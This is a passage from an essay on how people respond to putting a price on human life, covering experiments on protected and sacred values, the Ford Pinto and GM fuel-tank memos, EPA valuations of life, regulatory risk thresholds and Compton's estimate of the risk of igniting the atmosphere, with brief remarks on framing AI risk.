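People who had accepted no harm at all still approved the wheat in 43% of cases when harm was very unlikely. Even the 12 participants who had also called it immoral to risk such harm approved it in 38% of cases. They may have treated a 1 in 10,000,000 chance as zero. If so, they had a poor grasp of the probability, and their value could still be absolute.

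To check this, Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm in a final experiment with 52 people. It covered ten kinds of harm, including refusing life-saving cancer surgery to someone who cannot pay. Participants said whether they would allow a policy with various chances of causing 1, 5, 25 or 125 instances of a harm. When the chance of one instance was 1 in 10,000,000, people with protected values allowed the policy more than half the time. They became less willing as the number of instances grew, and the number affected them about as much as it affected people without protected values. This contradicts the prediction that people with protected values would ignore quantity.

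Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". This description fits their results for the smallest risks better than those for larger ones. At a 1-in-10 chance of harm, people with protected values rejected the wheat more than nine times out of ten, even though the benefit was certain. The method may also have exaggerated how much people attend to numbers. Participants saw sixteen combinations of numbers together, which invites comparison, and the computer did not let them rate a worse case above a better one. If some participants answered more or less at random, this rule would have made them look sensitive to harm.

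The order of the questions also affected which policies people would allow. In the last experiment, participants who rated the policies first allowed 36% of those that conflicted with their protected values, while participants who first answered questions about their values allowed 18%. Baron and Leshner suggest that people try to be consistent with a principle they have just stated.

### Two ways to ask about the same fish

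In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin (2007) showed that changing the wording could reverse the result. They gave 74 undergraduates three problems about fish, forests and famine. In the first, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening the dam for a month each year would save them but wipe out some species downstream.

Half the students read that opening the dam would kill two species downstream. They said whether they would open it and then gave the largest number of species they would accept losing, much as in Baron's studies. The other half answered a series of yes-or-no questions about whether they would open the dam if it would kill 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species. Bartels and Medin scored everyone by the largest loss they would accept as a proportion of the loss they would prevent. A student who would open the dam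 if it killed 10 species, but no more, scored 0.5.

Students with more protected values accepted less harm when they had to name a limit (a correlation of −0.57), but more harm when they answered the series of questions (0.38). Bartels and Medin think that naming a limit draws attention to whether one should do any harm at all, while the series of questions implies that some trade-off is appropriate and leaves people to find the best one. In an analogy they borrow from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a woman may refuse to sell an heirloom at any price, but if she does decide to sell it, her respect for it may lead her to insist on the best possible price.

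Baron objected to the scoring. A student who believes one must always act to save the fish could say yes to all five questions without looking at the numbers, yet she would score 0.9, the maximum in that format, and appear to care a great deal about them. The same problem arises at the other end, where someone who never acts scores zero. The experiment therefore clearly shows that people with protected values can become more willing to accept harm when the question changes, but it is weaker evidence about whether they weigh the amount.

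The evidence is also weaker for human lives than for fish. In the famine problem, participants could send a food convoy to a larger refugee camp, which would save 1,000 people while 100 died at the smaller camp. The averages differed in the same direction as in the other problems, but the difference was not statistically reliable in either format. In the format where students named a limit, so many had a protected value that there were few others to compare them with.

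### Redescribing the trade-off

People respond to what a trade-off appears to be for, as well as to the format of the question. Tetlock's model offers a reason why redescribing a taboo trade-off as tragic or routine so often wins people over. In this model, when scarcity prevents people from fully honouring a sacred value, they welcome a description that lets them accept the choice and still regard the value as sacred.

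When Baron and Leshner asked participants to imagine benefits that might justify a forbidden act, those with protected values mostly thought of benefits of the same kind, such as saving more lives than the act would take. When two protected values conflicted, people mostly chose between them as they would between any others. The researchers asked 52 people to imagine being President of the United States and having to choose between cuts to two programmes, such as famine relief and enforcing laws against sweatshops. In 66% of the cases where participants had called both programmes protected, they did not think it immoral to cut either one to spare the other. They insisted that "choices like this can always be avoided" in only 23% of these cases, though that was more than the 12% for ordinary programmes.

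An official can often reveal such a conflict by pointing out what else the money would do. One of Baron and Leshner's problems concerned a public programme that spent its whole cancer budget on an expensive treatment, which cured 100 poor patients a year. A cheaper treatment could cure 1,000 people of an equally bad cancer for the same money. People who hear only that the programme has withdrawn a cure because of its cost will see a taboo trade-off. Mentioning the 1,000 other patients makes it a tragic one. This redescription is honest if the money goes to those patients, but an official who intends to spend it on offices could make the same claim.

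In the wheat experiment, people expressed protected values in 30% of cases when the benefit was cheaper production and higher profits for American farmers. They did so in 19% of cases when the wheat would increase supplies to countries short of grain, and also in 19% when it would halve child malnutrition. The possible harms were the same, so participants were evidently more willing to consider a risk for the sake of hungry people than for farmers' profits. But the size of the benefits also differed, and the effect disappeared when Baron and Leshner counted only people who also called the risk immoral. Ritov and Baron found that some people would sacrifice a value to prevent a loss but not to make a gain. A factory closure can be seen as a loss of jobs or as the absence of a gain in jobs, depending on the comparison, so an advocate has some freedom to choose the more acceptable description.

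Organizations that people expect to put communal obligations first have to be careful about how they describe prices. *From the Commercial to the Communal* (McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock, 2012) found that religious and pharmaceutical organizations upset consumers when they used openly commercial methods, such as setting prices by how much people value a product. Consumers knew these organizations had to bring in money but disliked hearing them talk like any other business. Fiske's theory of relationships implies that these organizations would do better to talk about sharing and care, and McGraw and colleagues investigated when such language works.

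Redescribing a taboo trade-off doesn't make it acceptable to everyone, as Tetlock's work on markets in organs and adoption rights shows. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary in *Tetlock and Taboo*, about 90% of respondents opposed these markets. Their main reasons were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that poor people would sell out of desperation, and that some other solution might exist. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor received vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income, and that every other method had failed. Even then, 60% remained opposed. This means that a third of the opponents changed their minds if the 60% is a share of all respondents, or two-fifths if it is a share of the original opponents.

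Practical objections account for a fair part of the opposition, but most people who gave practical reasons kept their opinion after Tetlock removed those reasons. Caplan thinks most people can't be satisfied. More charitably, respondents may not have believed in the vouchers or the guaranteed income, and someone who expects a government to drop both within a few years has a good reason to keep objecting.

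A leader might conclude that it is safer not to explain a trade-off. Caplan also describes an experiment in which students read about politicians who took a position on abortion. Some politicians denied any trade-off, some admitted one and said they were uncertain, and others explained the competing principles in detail. The more complex the explanation, the less the politician's own side trusted and respected him, and he gained little from the other side. Only students who were deeply ambivalent thought better of him for it. Abortion sets sacred values against each other, so this experiment does not directly test reactions to pricing lives. It does suggest why a minister might prefer to say only that she has "considered all the relevant factors", which lets her supporters assume that she considered the ones they care about.

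### When a better offer makes people angrier

Because people in laboratory studies change their positions so readily, some researchers have called sacred values "pseudosacred", meaning that people will compromise on a supposedly absolute commitment when keeping it requires too much sacrifice or the reward for dropping it is large enough. If so, a large enough payment should overcome almost any objection. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, with people who had far more at stake than American students asked about an imaginary forest.

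Researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers and 535 Palestinian refugees in the West Bank and Gaza, along with 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed compromise on the issues in question. Some also refused to compromise in exchange for peace, however great the benefit to their people. This group, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

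Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version asked Palestinian students to recognize the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel, and provided for a Palestinian state in 99% of the West Bank and Gaza. In the second version, Israel would also pay $1 billion a year for ten years. In the third, Israel would not pay this money, but would recognize the Palestinians' right to a state and apologize for the wrongs done to them.

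Money made the deal more acceptable to participants who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists, it increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition. The pattern also held among settlers when the United States would pay their own country $1 billion a year for a century, so absolutists were probably not just insulted by a bribe from an enemy. Another version, which promised the settlers prosperity and an end to war and terrorism instead of money, backfired too.

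The symbolic concession had the opposite effect. Among absolutist students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. If 30 in 100 reacted that strongly to the basic deal, about 18 in 100 would after the concession. Among absolutist settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters when Palestinians gave up something sacred in return. Participants did not become noticeably more confident that the deal would work, so they were probably not responding to better prospects of peace. Such a concession shows that the other side is also giving up something it considers beyond price, which makes the deal more like a tragic trade-off than a sale.

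This evidence is limited because the deals were imaginary and participants only reported their feelings and what they would support. Absolutists may also have differed from the others in many ways, since the researchers could not assign people to be absolutists at random. But political leaders talked in similar terms. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, told the researchers that negotiation over the refugees' right of return could follow if Israel apologized for the events of 1948. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod compared leaders' responses with those of the people they represented and looked for ways to use such gestures in negotiations.

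These results are hard to reconcile with the wheat experiment, in which people with protected values became more willing to approve as the benefit grew more likely. Both groups of researchers identified absolute values by asking much the same question, whether any benefit could be great enough. A student who has barely thought about genetically engineered wheat and a refugee who has spent his life waiting to return home can both answer no. The student may change his answer when he sees the numbers, whereas the refugee may be insulted by them. Also, nobody was trying to buy the student's consent. When someone says that human life has no price, it is unclear whether she is more like the student or the refugee, and she may well be like the student when thinking about air pollution and like the refugee when thinking about her daughter.

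### A prediction for small chances of enormous losses

None of these experiments included a question about a small chance of killing a very large number of people, so what follows is a prediction. Suppose a government tells the public that a new technology will bring large benefits but has some stated chance of killing everyone.

People's reactions should then depend more on the stated probability than on the number of expected deaths. A 1-in-10,000,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. Many people who would never let a company kill 800 people for profit would probably accept that chance, because they would treat it as nearly zero. At 1 in 10, most people who regard lives as priceless would probably refuse, as they did with the wheat, and few would change their minds if told more about the benefits.

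Stating the same risk over a shorter period should also make it more acceptable. A 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster each year comes to about 1 in 1,000 over a century. People with protected values approved the wheat in 28% of cases when the probability was 1 in 100,000 and in 10% when it was 1 in 1,000, so a government that quotes the annual figure can expect less resistance than one that quotes the figure for the century. People with protected values might be harder to persuade if they were first asked whether it is ever right to gamble with human lives.

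How advocates describe the benefits should also matter. Mentioning profits or economic growth invites people to see a taboo trade-off, while talking about patients the technology could cure presents a tragic one. Comparing AI development to a risky operation on someone who will otherwise die also presents the trade-off as tragic. Offering money to every household could easily anger people who firmly believe that nobody may take such a risk even more. If Ginges and colleagues' results carry over, developers would do better with these people by giving up something the developers themselves hold sacred, although it is not obvious what that would be.

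## Companies and regulators that price safety

How people respond to a price on life may also depend on who sets it and why. In 1973 two Ford employees, E. F. Grush and C. S. Saunby, estimated what it would cost to make vehicles leak less fuel when they roll over, and what the improvement would be worth. The American magazine Mother Jones (1977) later published their figures in an attack on the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car that could catch fire when hit from behind.

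| | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicle fires prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost for 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

On these figures the change would cost almost three times what it was worth. But if Grush and Saunby had priced each death at about $690,000 and left everything else alone, the benefits would have equalled the costs. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives about $7 million in 2000 dollars as a typical value of a statistical life, or roughly $1.8 million in 1973 dollars. Workers in 1973 were poorer and might have accepted less money for taking a risk, but even at half that value, the benefits would have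 exceeded the costs.

### What the Pinto memo was for

In the story most people remember, Ford calculated that paying the families of burned Pinto drivers would be cheaper than spending $11 to fix each car. Even scholars repeat parts of it. MacCoun wrote in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Ford had rejected an $11 alteration to each Pinto because of a cost-benefit analysis.

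The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. According to Viscusi, who cites Schwartz, Ford made the calculation because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, was considering a new rule. The calculation dealt with rollovers, whereas the Pinto was notorious for burning after rear-end collisions. The words "static rollover test" even appear in the heading that Mother Jones printed above the figures. The calculation also covered far too many vehicles for them all to be Pintos. According to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which draws heavily on Schwartz, NHTSA estimated that Ford's 1978 recall of the Pinto and its near-twin, the Mercury Bobcat, would involve 1.4 million cars.

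Accounts differ on where the $200,000 came from. Viscusi traces it to what courts typically awarded for a death. A teaching handout from AGSM, an Australian business school, attributes it to NHTSA and lists its parts, including $173,000 for lost productivity and smaller sums for hospital bills and insurance administration. The handout is more convincing, because the list looks like an official tally of what an accident costs society rather than an average court award. If the handout is right, Ford took its price for a life from the regulator it was trying to persuade. Either way, most of the figure represented lost earnings, and it left out almost all of what people would pay to stay alive.

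The Pinto may still have been unsafe. *Polishing up the Pinto* gives its rate of fatal accidents with fire as 7.0 a year for every million cars on the road, slightly below the 7.3 for all small cars. But in fires after rear-end collisions, the accidents that made it notorious, its death rate was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars. Schwartz cautioned against reading much into this gap, partly because the comparison included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine in the back and its fuel tank elsewhere. The memo was not about the Pinto, but in it Ford did use a price on life to argue against a safety measure.

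The public anger had consequences for Ford. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, meant as punishment on top of compensation, to Richard Grimshaw, who was 13 when the Pinto he was riding in burned. A judge later reduced the punitive damages to $3.5 million. Prosecutors in Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after another fatal fire. Ford had the trial moved some fifty miles because it feared local prejudice, according to the law professor Richard Epstein. The jury acquitted the company.

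### How jurors treat a company that calculates

General Motors (GM) had a similar memo, written in 1973 by an engineer named Edward Ivey. He also valued a life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing deaths in fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car, though he added that a human death was "really beyond value, subjectively". The memo resurfaced in 1999, when six people who had suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu sued the company. Their lawyers argued that GM could have moved the fuel tank out of danger for $8.59 per car. At $1.8 million per life, Ivey's $2.20 becomes about $20, which would have justified the cost of moving the tank. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which a judge later cut to about $1 billion. One juror told reporters he felt that people were "just like numbers" to GM.

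*Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) tested whether jurors punish the calculation itself, using 489 people eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a story about a car company that had decided against a safer electrical system. In the versions described here, the safer design would have cost $400 per vehicle, or $40 million in total, and prevented ten expected deaths, which is $4 million per life. A court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed its design. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any and how much. A follow-up study (Viscusi, 2002) gave two further versions to 206 more people.

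| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought any risk was small | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000, the court's award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as NHTSA then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company never used (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
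| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that valued life most highly received the heaviest punishment, although it had followed the government's practice and its figures supported its decision. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million served as an anchor, a number people start from when they have no other way to choose an amount. Participants who wanted the company to take safety more seriously would then name a sum well above its figure. The medians fit this explanation, since $3.5 million is a little over four times $800,000, and $10 million is a little over three times $3 million. But if anchoring explains the difference, people were not necessarily angrier at the company with the higher figure.

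The first two rows of the table are better evidence that people dislike the calculation, because the award rose when the company made one at all. But the two companies also differed in what they knew. The first thought its design posed no significant risk, while the second had estimated the deaths and accepted them. Many people consider it worse to accept a danger knowingly than to overlook it, whether or not anyone has put a price on the lives. In an earlier case against GM over another fire, jurors kept repeating afterwards that "they knew". Viscusi could have separated the two explanations by including a company that estimated the deaths and rejected the safer design without putting a dollar value on the lives.

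Most participants also wanted to punish the company that had calculated nothing, so pricing lives was not their main reason for punishing companies. It is unclear whether it made them more likely to punish. Viscusi wrote in his 2000 abstract that analysis made punitive awards more frequent, but in his 2015 account only the size of the awards rose. With 85% already in favour of punitive awards, there was little room for an increase.

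Participants were most lenient when they read that earlier analyses had led to stronger doors and better stability, and that the company had chosen other changes that "might save more lives at less cost". This wording presents the decision as a choice between some lives and others rather than between lives and money, as does pointing out the 1,000 cancer patients whom a cheaper treatment would cure. The median award fell back to $1 million, the same as when the company had done no analysis. The share who wanted to punish also fell, from 85% to 76%, but this is less convincing because only about a hundred people read this version and a nine-point gap could be due to chance.

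### Why a company might prefer not to know

A company lawyer who read these results might advise against making such calculations. If the company calculates and then rejects a safety measure, its own documents will help the plaintiff. If it raises the value it places on a life to the government's figure, it may face an even larger award. A company that never estimates how many people a design will kill can say in its defense that it didn't know.

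A company's safety calculation also looks worse after an accident than before. When the company chose the design, the lives at stake were statistical, but jurors meet the victim or the grieving family. In a case against Chrysler over a boy who died when a minivan's rear door opened, the safer latch would have cost $0.50 per vehicle. Hardly anyone would refuse to spend $0.50 to save that boy, but the company was deciding for every minivan it would sell, most of which would never crash in that way. Judge Frank Easterbrook made the same point about a passenger hurt on an escalator, who comes to court "as a person, not a probability". The court does not see the people who would be hurt if the escalator's stop button were harder to reach.

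The law gives companies conflicting signals. Two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, the Supreme Court of California encouraged manufacturers to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. According to *Polishing up the Pinto*, Schwartz thought many companies were still reluctant to do so because juries found the practice unconscionable.

Viscusi thinks fear of such juries may have contributed to a later scandal at GM. In 2014 the company began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches, to which it attributed 13 deaths. Staff had orders to avoid the word "defect", and managers used what they called the "GM nod", agreeing in meetings to act when everyone knew nobody would. The company's 315-page internal review mentioned no safety study of the switch. Yet a study would have favoured a recall. At the $9.1 million per life that the US Department of Transportation then used,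 preventing 13 deaths was worth $118 million, while a recall would have cost about $100 million. The administrator of GM's compensation fund later accepted 50 death claims, which raises the benefit to $455 million.

Viscusi acknowledges that nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused GM's silence. A company also has simpler reasons to avoid discussing a defect, such as the cost of repairs and the embarrassment of a recall. His courtroom evidence is selective too. He notes that companies had made risk analyses in five of the ten cases in which juries awarded at least $100 million in punitive damages against American car makers. But when a company builds a safer car because of a risk analysis, the accident may never happen, and no jury hears about the analysis. So we can't tell from these cases whether companies that analyze risks do worse overall. They may save more by preventing accidents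 than they lose in the cases that still go to trial.

As a remedy, Viscusi proposes legal protection for companies that use the government's methods and its value of a statistical life. If a company's analysis showed that a safety feature cost more than it was worth, the company could present the analysis in its defence, but the victim's lawyers could not introduce it first. The protection would not apply if the analysis showed that the feature was worth its cost and the company left it out anyway. This would give companies a reason to use a realistic price. It would not prevent them from underestimating how many people a design will kill, so Viscusi also suggests that the Department of Transportation could review the analyses.

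### The senior discount

Regulators have also angered people by pricing lives, though they don't sell the products whose dangers they assess. Seelye and Tierney (2003), in *The New York Times*, described two EPA studies that included an alternative estimate of the benefits of cleaner air. In that estimate, the agency valued preventing a death at $3.7 million for someone under 70 and $2.3 million for someone over 70. One study concerned snowmobile emissions and the other Clear Skies, the Bush administration's plan for power plants. According to the Center for Effective Government's *EPA Blasted for 'Senior Death Discount'* (2003), the White House budget office had pressed the agency to use the method.

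The discount could change which rules looked worthwhile. Suppose a rule would cost $3 billion and prevent 1,000 deaths, 750 of them among people over 70. At $3.7 million per death prevented, the benefits would be $3.7 billion, but the discount would reduce them to $2.65 billion, less than the rule's cost. Air pollution is particularly dangerous to older people, so the discount lowered the estimated benefits of the rules that would help them most.

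One economic argument for treating ages differently is that older people have fewer years left to lose, so they might pay less to reduce a risk. But EPA's *Public Listening Sessions* quotes the White House budget office itself as concluding that the evidence was "mixed".

Older people protested at the EPA's public meetings across the country. At a demonstration in Los Angeles, some wore stickers that read "Senior Discount, 37% Off", and one man brought his 87-year-old mother in her wheelchair (Los Angeles Times, *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*). At the last meeting, in May 2003, EPA head Christine Todd Whitman announced that the agency would stop using the discount. She said, "I'm not in the business of putting a price on life", and EPA officials said they had never used the discount to set policy (Los Angeles Times, 2003).

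The agency kept pricing lives and dropped only the lower price for older people. That was apparently enough to satisfy most of the protesters, who had complained on their stickers about the 37% discount, not the $3.7 million. Some did object to any price, at least for a grandparent. But equal treatment can itself be a sacred value, and people may tolerate a price on everyone's life as long as nobody's is lower.

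The economists Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten defended the discount with a story about a fire chief who had to choose whether to rescue old people or toddlers. Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* replied that a real fire chief would have enough pumps for both. Baron and Spranca predicted that people with protected values would deny the trade-off in this way. The reply may be fair for pumps, which a town can buy in advance, but it works less well for national clean-air rules, because at some point the next rule will cost more than the public is willing to pay.

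### When the EPA stopped pricing clean air

The EPA drew the opposite complaint in January 2026, when it decided to stop pricing the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. It announced this in its economic analysis of a rule on power-plant turbines. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) notes that the rule also weakened limits on the turbines' pollution. The agency said it would keep estimating the quantity of emissions until it was "confident enough in the modeling" to value their effects again. It therefore did not formally set the value of a life at zero or rule out restoring the dollar figures.

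The EPA considered its earlier figures falsely precise, particularly now that emissions had fallen and their effects had become harder to estimate. Great Lakes Now reports that the agency did not deny that polluted air shortens lives. After the story broke, the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote that it would "still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits". But Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* points out that the turbine rule contained no analysis of health benefits. The rule included an estimate of how much pollution it would prevent, but not of how many deaths.

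*E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (Joselow, 2026) reported that critics objected mainly because the agency would still count the cost to industry in dollars. An official who compares $500 million in costs with tons of soot has no common unit, and may easily give the soot too little weight. The dollar value of health benefits had previously been a strong argument for regulation. Under President Biden, the EPA had estimated that a rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, according to Newsday. Joe Goffman, who ran the agency's air office in those years, told Bloomberg Law (*Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*, 2026) that the change was part of a "long running battle" dating back to Trump's first term.

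The agency's point about precision has some merit. "As much as $77" is the top of a range, and people tend to forget the qualification. But the usual remedy for false precision is to publish the whole range. If a rule costs $1 billion and its benefits are between $2 billion and $8 billion, the benefits exceed the cost even at the low end. If they are between $200 million and $8 billion, officials need to know that the rule might not be worth its cost, which a single figure would hide. If the agency leaves the benefits out, officials can't tell these two cases apart.

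### Who sets the price and who gains from it

| Price | Who calculated | Who would pay for more safety | How they used the price | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's $200,000 | The car maker | Ford and its customers | To argue against a safety rule | A company had priced lives, and priced them low |
| The senior discount | The EPA, under pressure from the White House | Polluting industries and their customers | To give a lower estimate of the benefits of clean air | Older people counted for less |
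| The EPA's clean-air values before 2026 | The EPA | Polluting industries and their customers | To justify stricter limits | The agency had stopped using them |

In all three cases, the critics opposed whatever made protection look less worthwhile. They attacked a price that Ford used to resist a rule, attacked a discount that shrank the benefits of cleaner air, and defended a price that supported stricter limits. People may therefore accept a price on life more readily when it helps to save lives, just as readers judged the hospital director leniently when he quickly chose the boy over the money. Who gains from a low figure probably matters too. Ford would have saved money if NHTSA had accepted its argument, so even people who had no objection to pricing lives had good reason to distrust its arithmetic.

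These cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. The critics of 2026 also included lawyers, journalists and a former official, who knew what the figures were for. The general public had probably never heard of the EPA's price, and might well have disliked it. Viscusi's jurors gave a company no credit for using the government's figure of $3 million per life when it rejected a safer design. They might have judged a regulator that did the same less harshly, because it had nothing to gain, or more harshly, because they expect a regulator to protect them.

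## Setting an acceptable level of risk, from industrial hazards to AI

A regulator can limit a danger without mentioning money, by naming the highest chance of death it will allow. Suppose a government decides that industry may not expose anyone to more than a 1-in-1,000,000 risk of death each year. If all 70 million people in the country ran exactly that risk, the expected number of deaths would be

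70,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 70 a year.

The country is imaginary, but many regulators do limit individual risk to 1 in a million a year, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The paper reviews such limits to advise AI companies.

Such a limit would permit at most seventy deaths. The Open University points out in its teaching material that one in a million is an upper bound, and that the true risk may be much lower or even zero. People who live far from any factory would also run less risk than those next door. But someone may live near several hazards that each stay just within the limit, so it matters how many hazards a limit covers. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together,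 which barely changed the permitted total.

A limit and a price per life can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the government could reduce the 70 deaths to 60 for $20 million, or $2 million per death prevented. An official who valued a statistical life at $14.2 million would spend the money, but one who only had to keep within the limit would have no reason to. Now suppose the country is above the limit, and getting down to it would cost $1 billion per death prevented, which is far more than the first official would spend. The official bound by the limit would have to spend it anyway.

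A limit on risk can still offend people, even though it contains no sum of money. Anyone can multiply a yearly limit of 1 in a million by a population of 70 million, and the government will then appear to have announced that it will let 70 people die every year. People will also ask what the deaths are for, and if the answer is cheaper electricity, they will again see a taboo trade-off between lives and money. A minister defending the limit will naturally quote the 1 in a million, and an opponent will quote the equally accurate 70.

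Some people would rather have no risk at all. Halving a risk of 2 in a million would prevent 70 expected deaths a year in this country, and so would eliminating a risk of 1 in a million, but only eliminating the risk means that nobody has permitted any deaths from it. In Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment, people who had ruled out any harm usually rejected even the smallest chance of it. They may have had a practical reason, since anybody can check that a factory has closed, but most people have to trust an engineer who says a factory's risk is 1 in a million.

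### The British bands

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, judges risks against two limits. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where major accidents could happen, traces this approach to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. For the British nuclear industry, Koessler and colleagues report that a plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

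If all 70 million people ran the risk at the top of the middle band, 7,000 would be expected to die each year, compared with 70 at the bottom. Within that band, the operator has to compare costs with lives, which requires putting a price on a life. The word "grossly" favours safety, however. If officials valued a life at $10 million and understood "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than three times the benefit, they would require any measure that cost up to $30 million per expected death prevented. Above the band, they would not accept cost as an excuse. People who think life has no price might find this easier to accept than plain cost-benefit analysis, though critics of ALARP complain that it is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

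Koessler and colleagues found three main methods for setting risk limits: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied other industries. Their limits on the risk to an individual are often the same, but their limits for large accidents differ enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British authorities treat a chance of 1 in a million a year as acceptable in the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office considers even 1 in a billion, a thousandth of the British figure, unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels.

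Such differences can be reasonable because the acceptable level of risk depends on the alternatives. In its document on nuclear power, HSE says that hazards differ between industries and that people may accept some more readily than others. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. If a nuclear plant would replace a coal plant that kills more people, rejecting it for exceeding a fixed limit would lead to more deaths. The same plant might be a poor choice if the country could build something safer for the same money. A single limit for all technologies leaves out these comparisons, although it makes it harder for an industry to argue that its own case is special.

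### Chosen and imposed risks

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, also wanted to limit the risk from nuclear power to about 1 in 10,000 a year. According to Khlaaf and West's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), he considered this equivalent to the everyday risks that people normally accept.

People choose many of those routine risks, which weakens the comparison. A woman who drives to work benefits from the risk she takes, and she can slow down or take the train. If a company builds a reactor near her house, she may gain little from it and cannot switch it off. She could accept the risk of driving and object to an equal risk from the reactor without contradicting herself. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected as a criterion separate from any limit on probability. *The UK regulatory approach to the management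 of risks* likewise accepts that society may want to control risks that offend its sense of fairness.

The physicist Arthur Compton was unusually frank about imposing a risk. During the Second World War, he approved Enrico Fermi's experiment to build the world's first artificial nuclear reactor under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how Compton chose not to tell the university's president, the legal scholar Robert Maynard Hutchins. Compton reasoned that he should not ask a lawyer to judge nuclear physics, and he later admitted that Hutchins, thinking of the university's welfare, could only have said no.

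The experiment succeeded, and many people would excuse Compton because of the war. Still, he expected Hutchins, who was responsible for the university, to refuse, and did not ask him for that reason. A lower probability of an accident would have made the decision safer, but it would not have given Hutchins any more say in it.

### Compton's three in a million

Compton later faced a similar decision with the whole world at risk. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts how Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the atomic bomb, told him that the heat of an atomic explosion might make light atoms fuse. The reaction might then spread through the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air and burn the entire planet.

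In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in the magazine *American Weekly*. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) reports that Compton told her he had decided not to go ahead with the bomb test if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million. He said the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

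Neither number seems to have come from a real calculation. Kent, a mathematical physicist, points out that the Los Alamos scientists who studied the question gave strong physical reasons why the fire could not spread. They admitted that their argument was complex and recommended further work, but they gave no probability, and their analysis provides no way to derive one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, one of the leading physicists on the project, about the matter. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the air would not catch fire.

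Buck might have misunderstood Compton, but Kent thinks this unlikely, because Compton apparently never corrected her. If a national magazine had wrongly accused him of gambling with humanity, he would surely have wanted to deny it. If Kent is right, Compton believed there had been a real chance of killing everyone, and that just under three in a million was low enough.

Compton also told Buck it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than "to run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, this rules out any risk, yet in the same interview he named a level of risk he had been willing to accept. Many people in the wheat experiment were just as inconsistent.

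Kent infers from the lack of controversy that the figure did not greatly worry the magazine's readers. If so, people are not always outraged by a stated chance of extinction. But these readers learned of the risk 14 years after the test, when they knew the atmosphere had survived, and the decision had been made during a war against a hated enemy. People may react very differently to a risk that somebody still intends to take.

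### Multiplying a small chance by everyone alive

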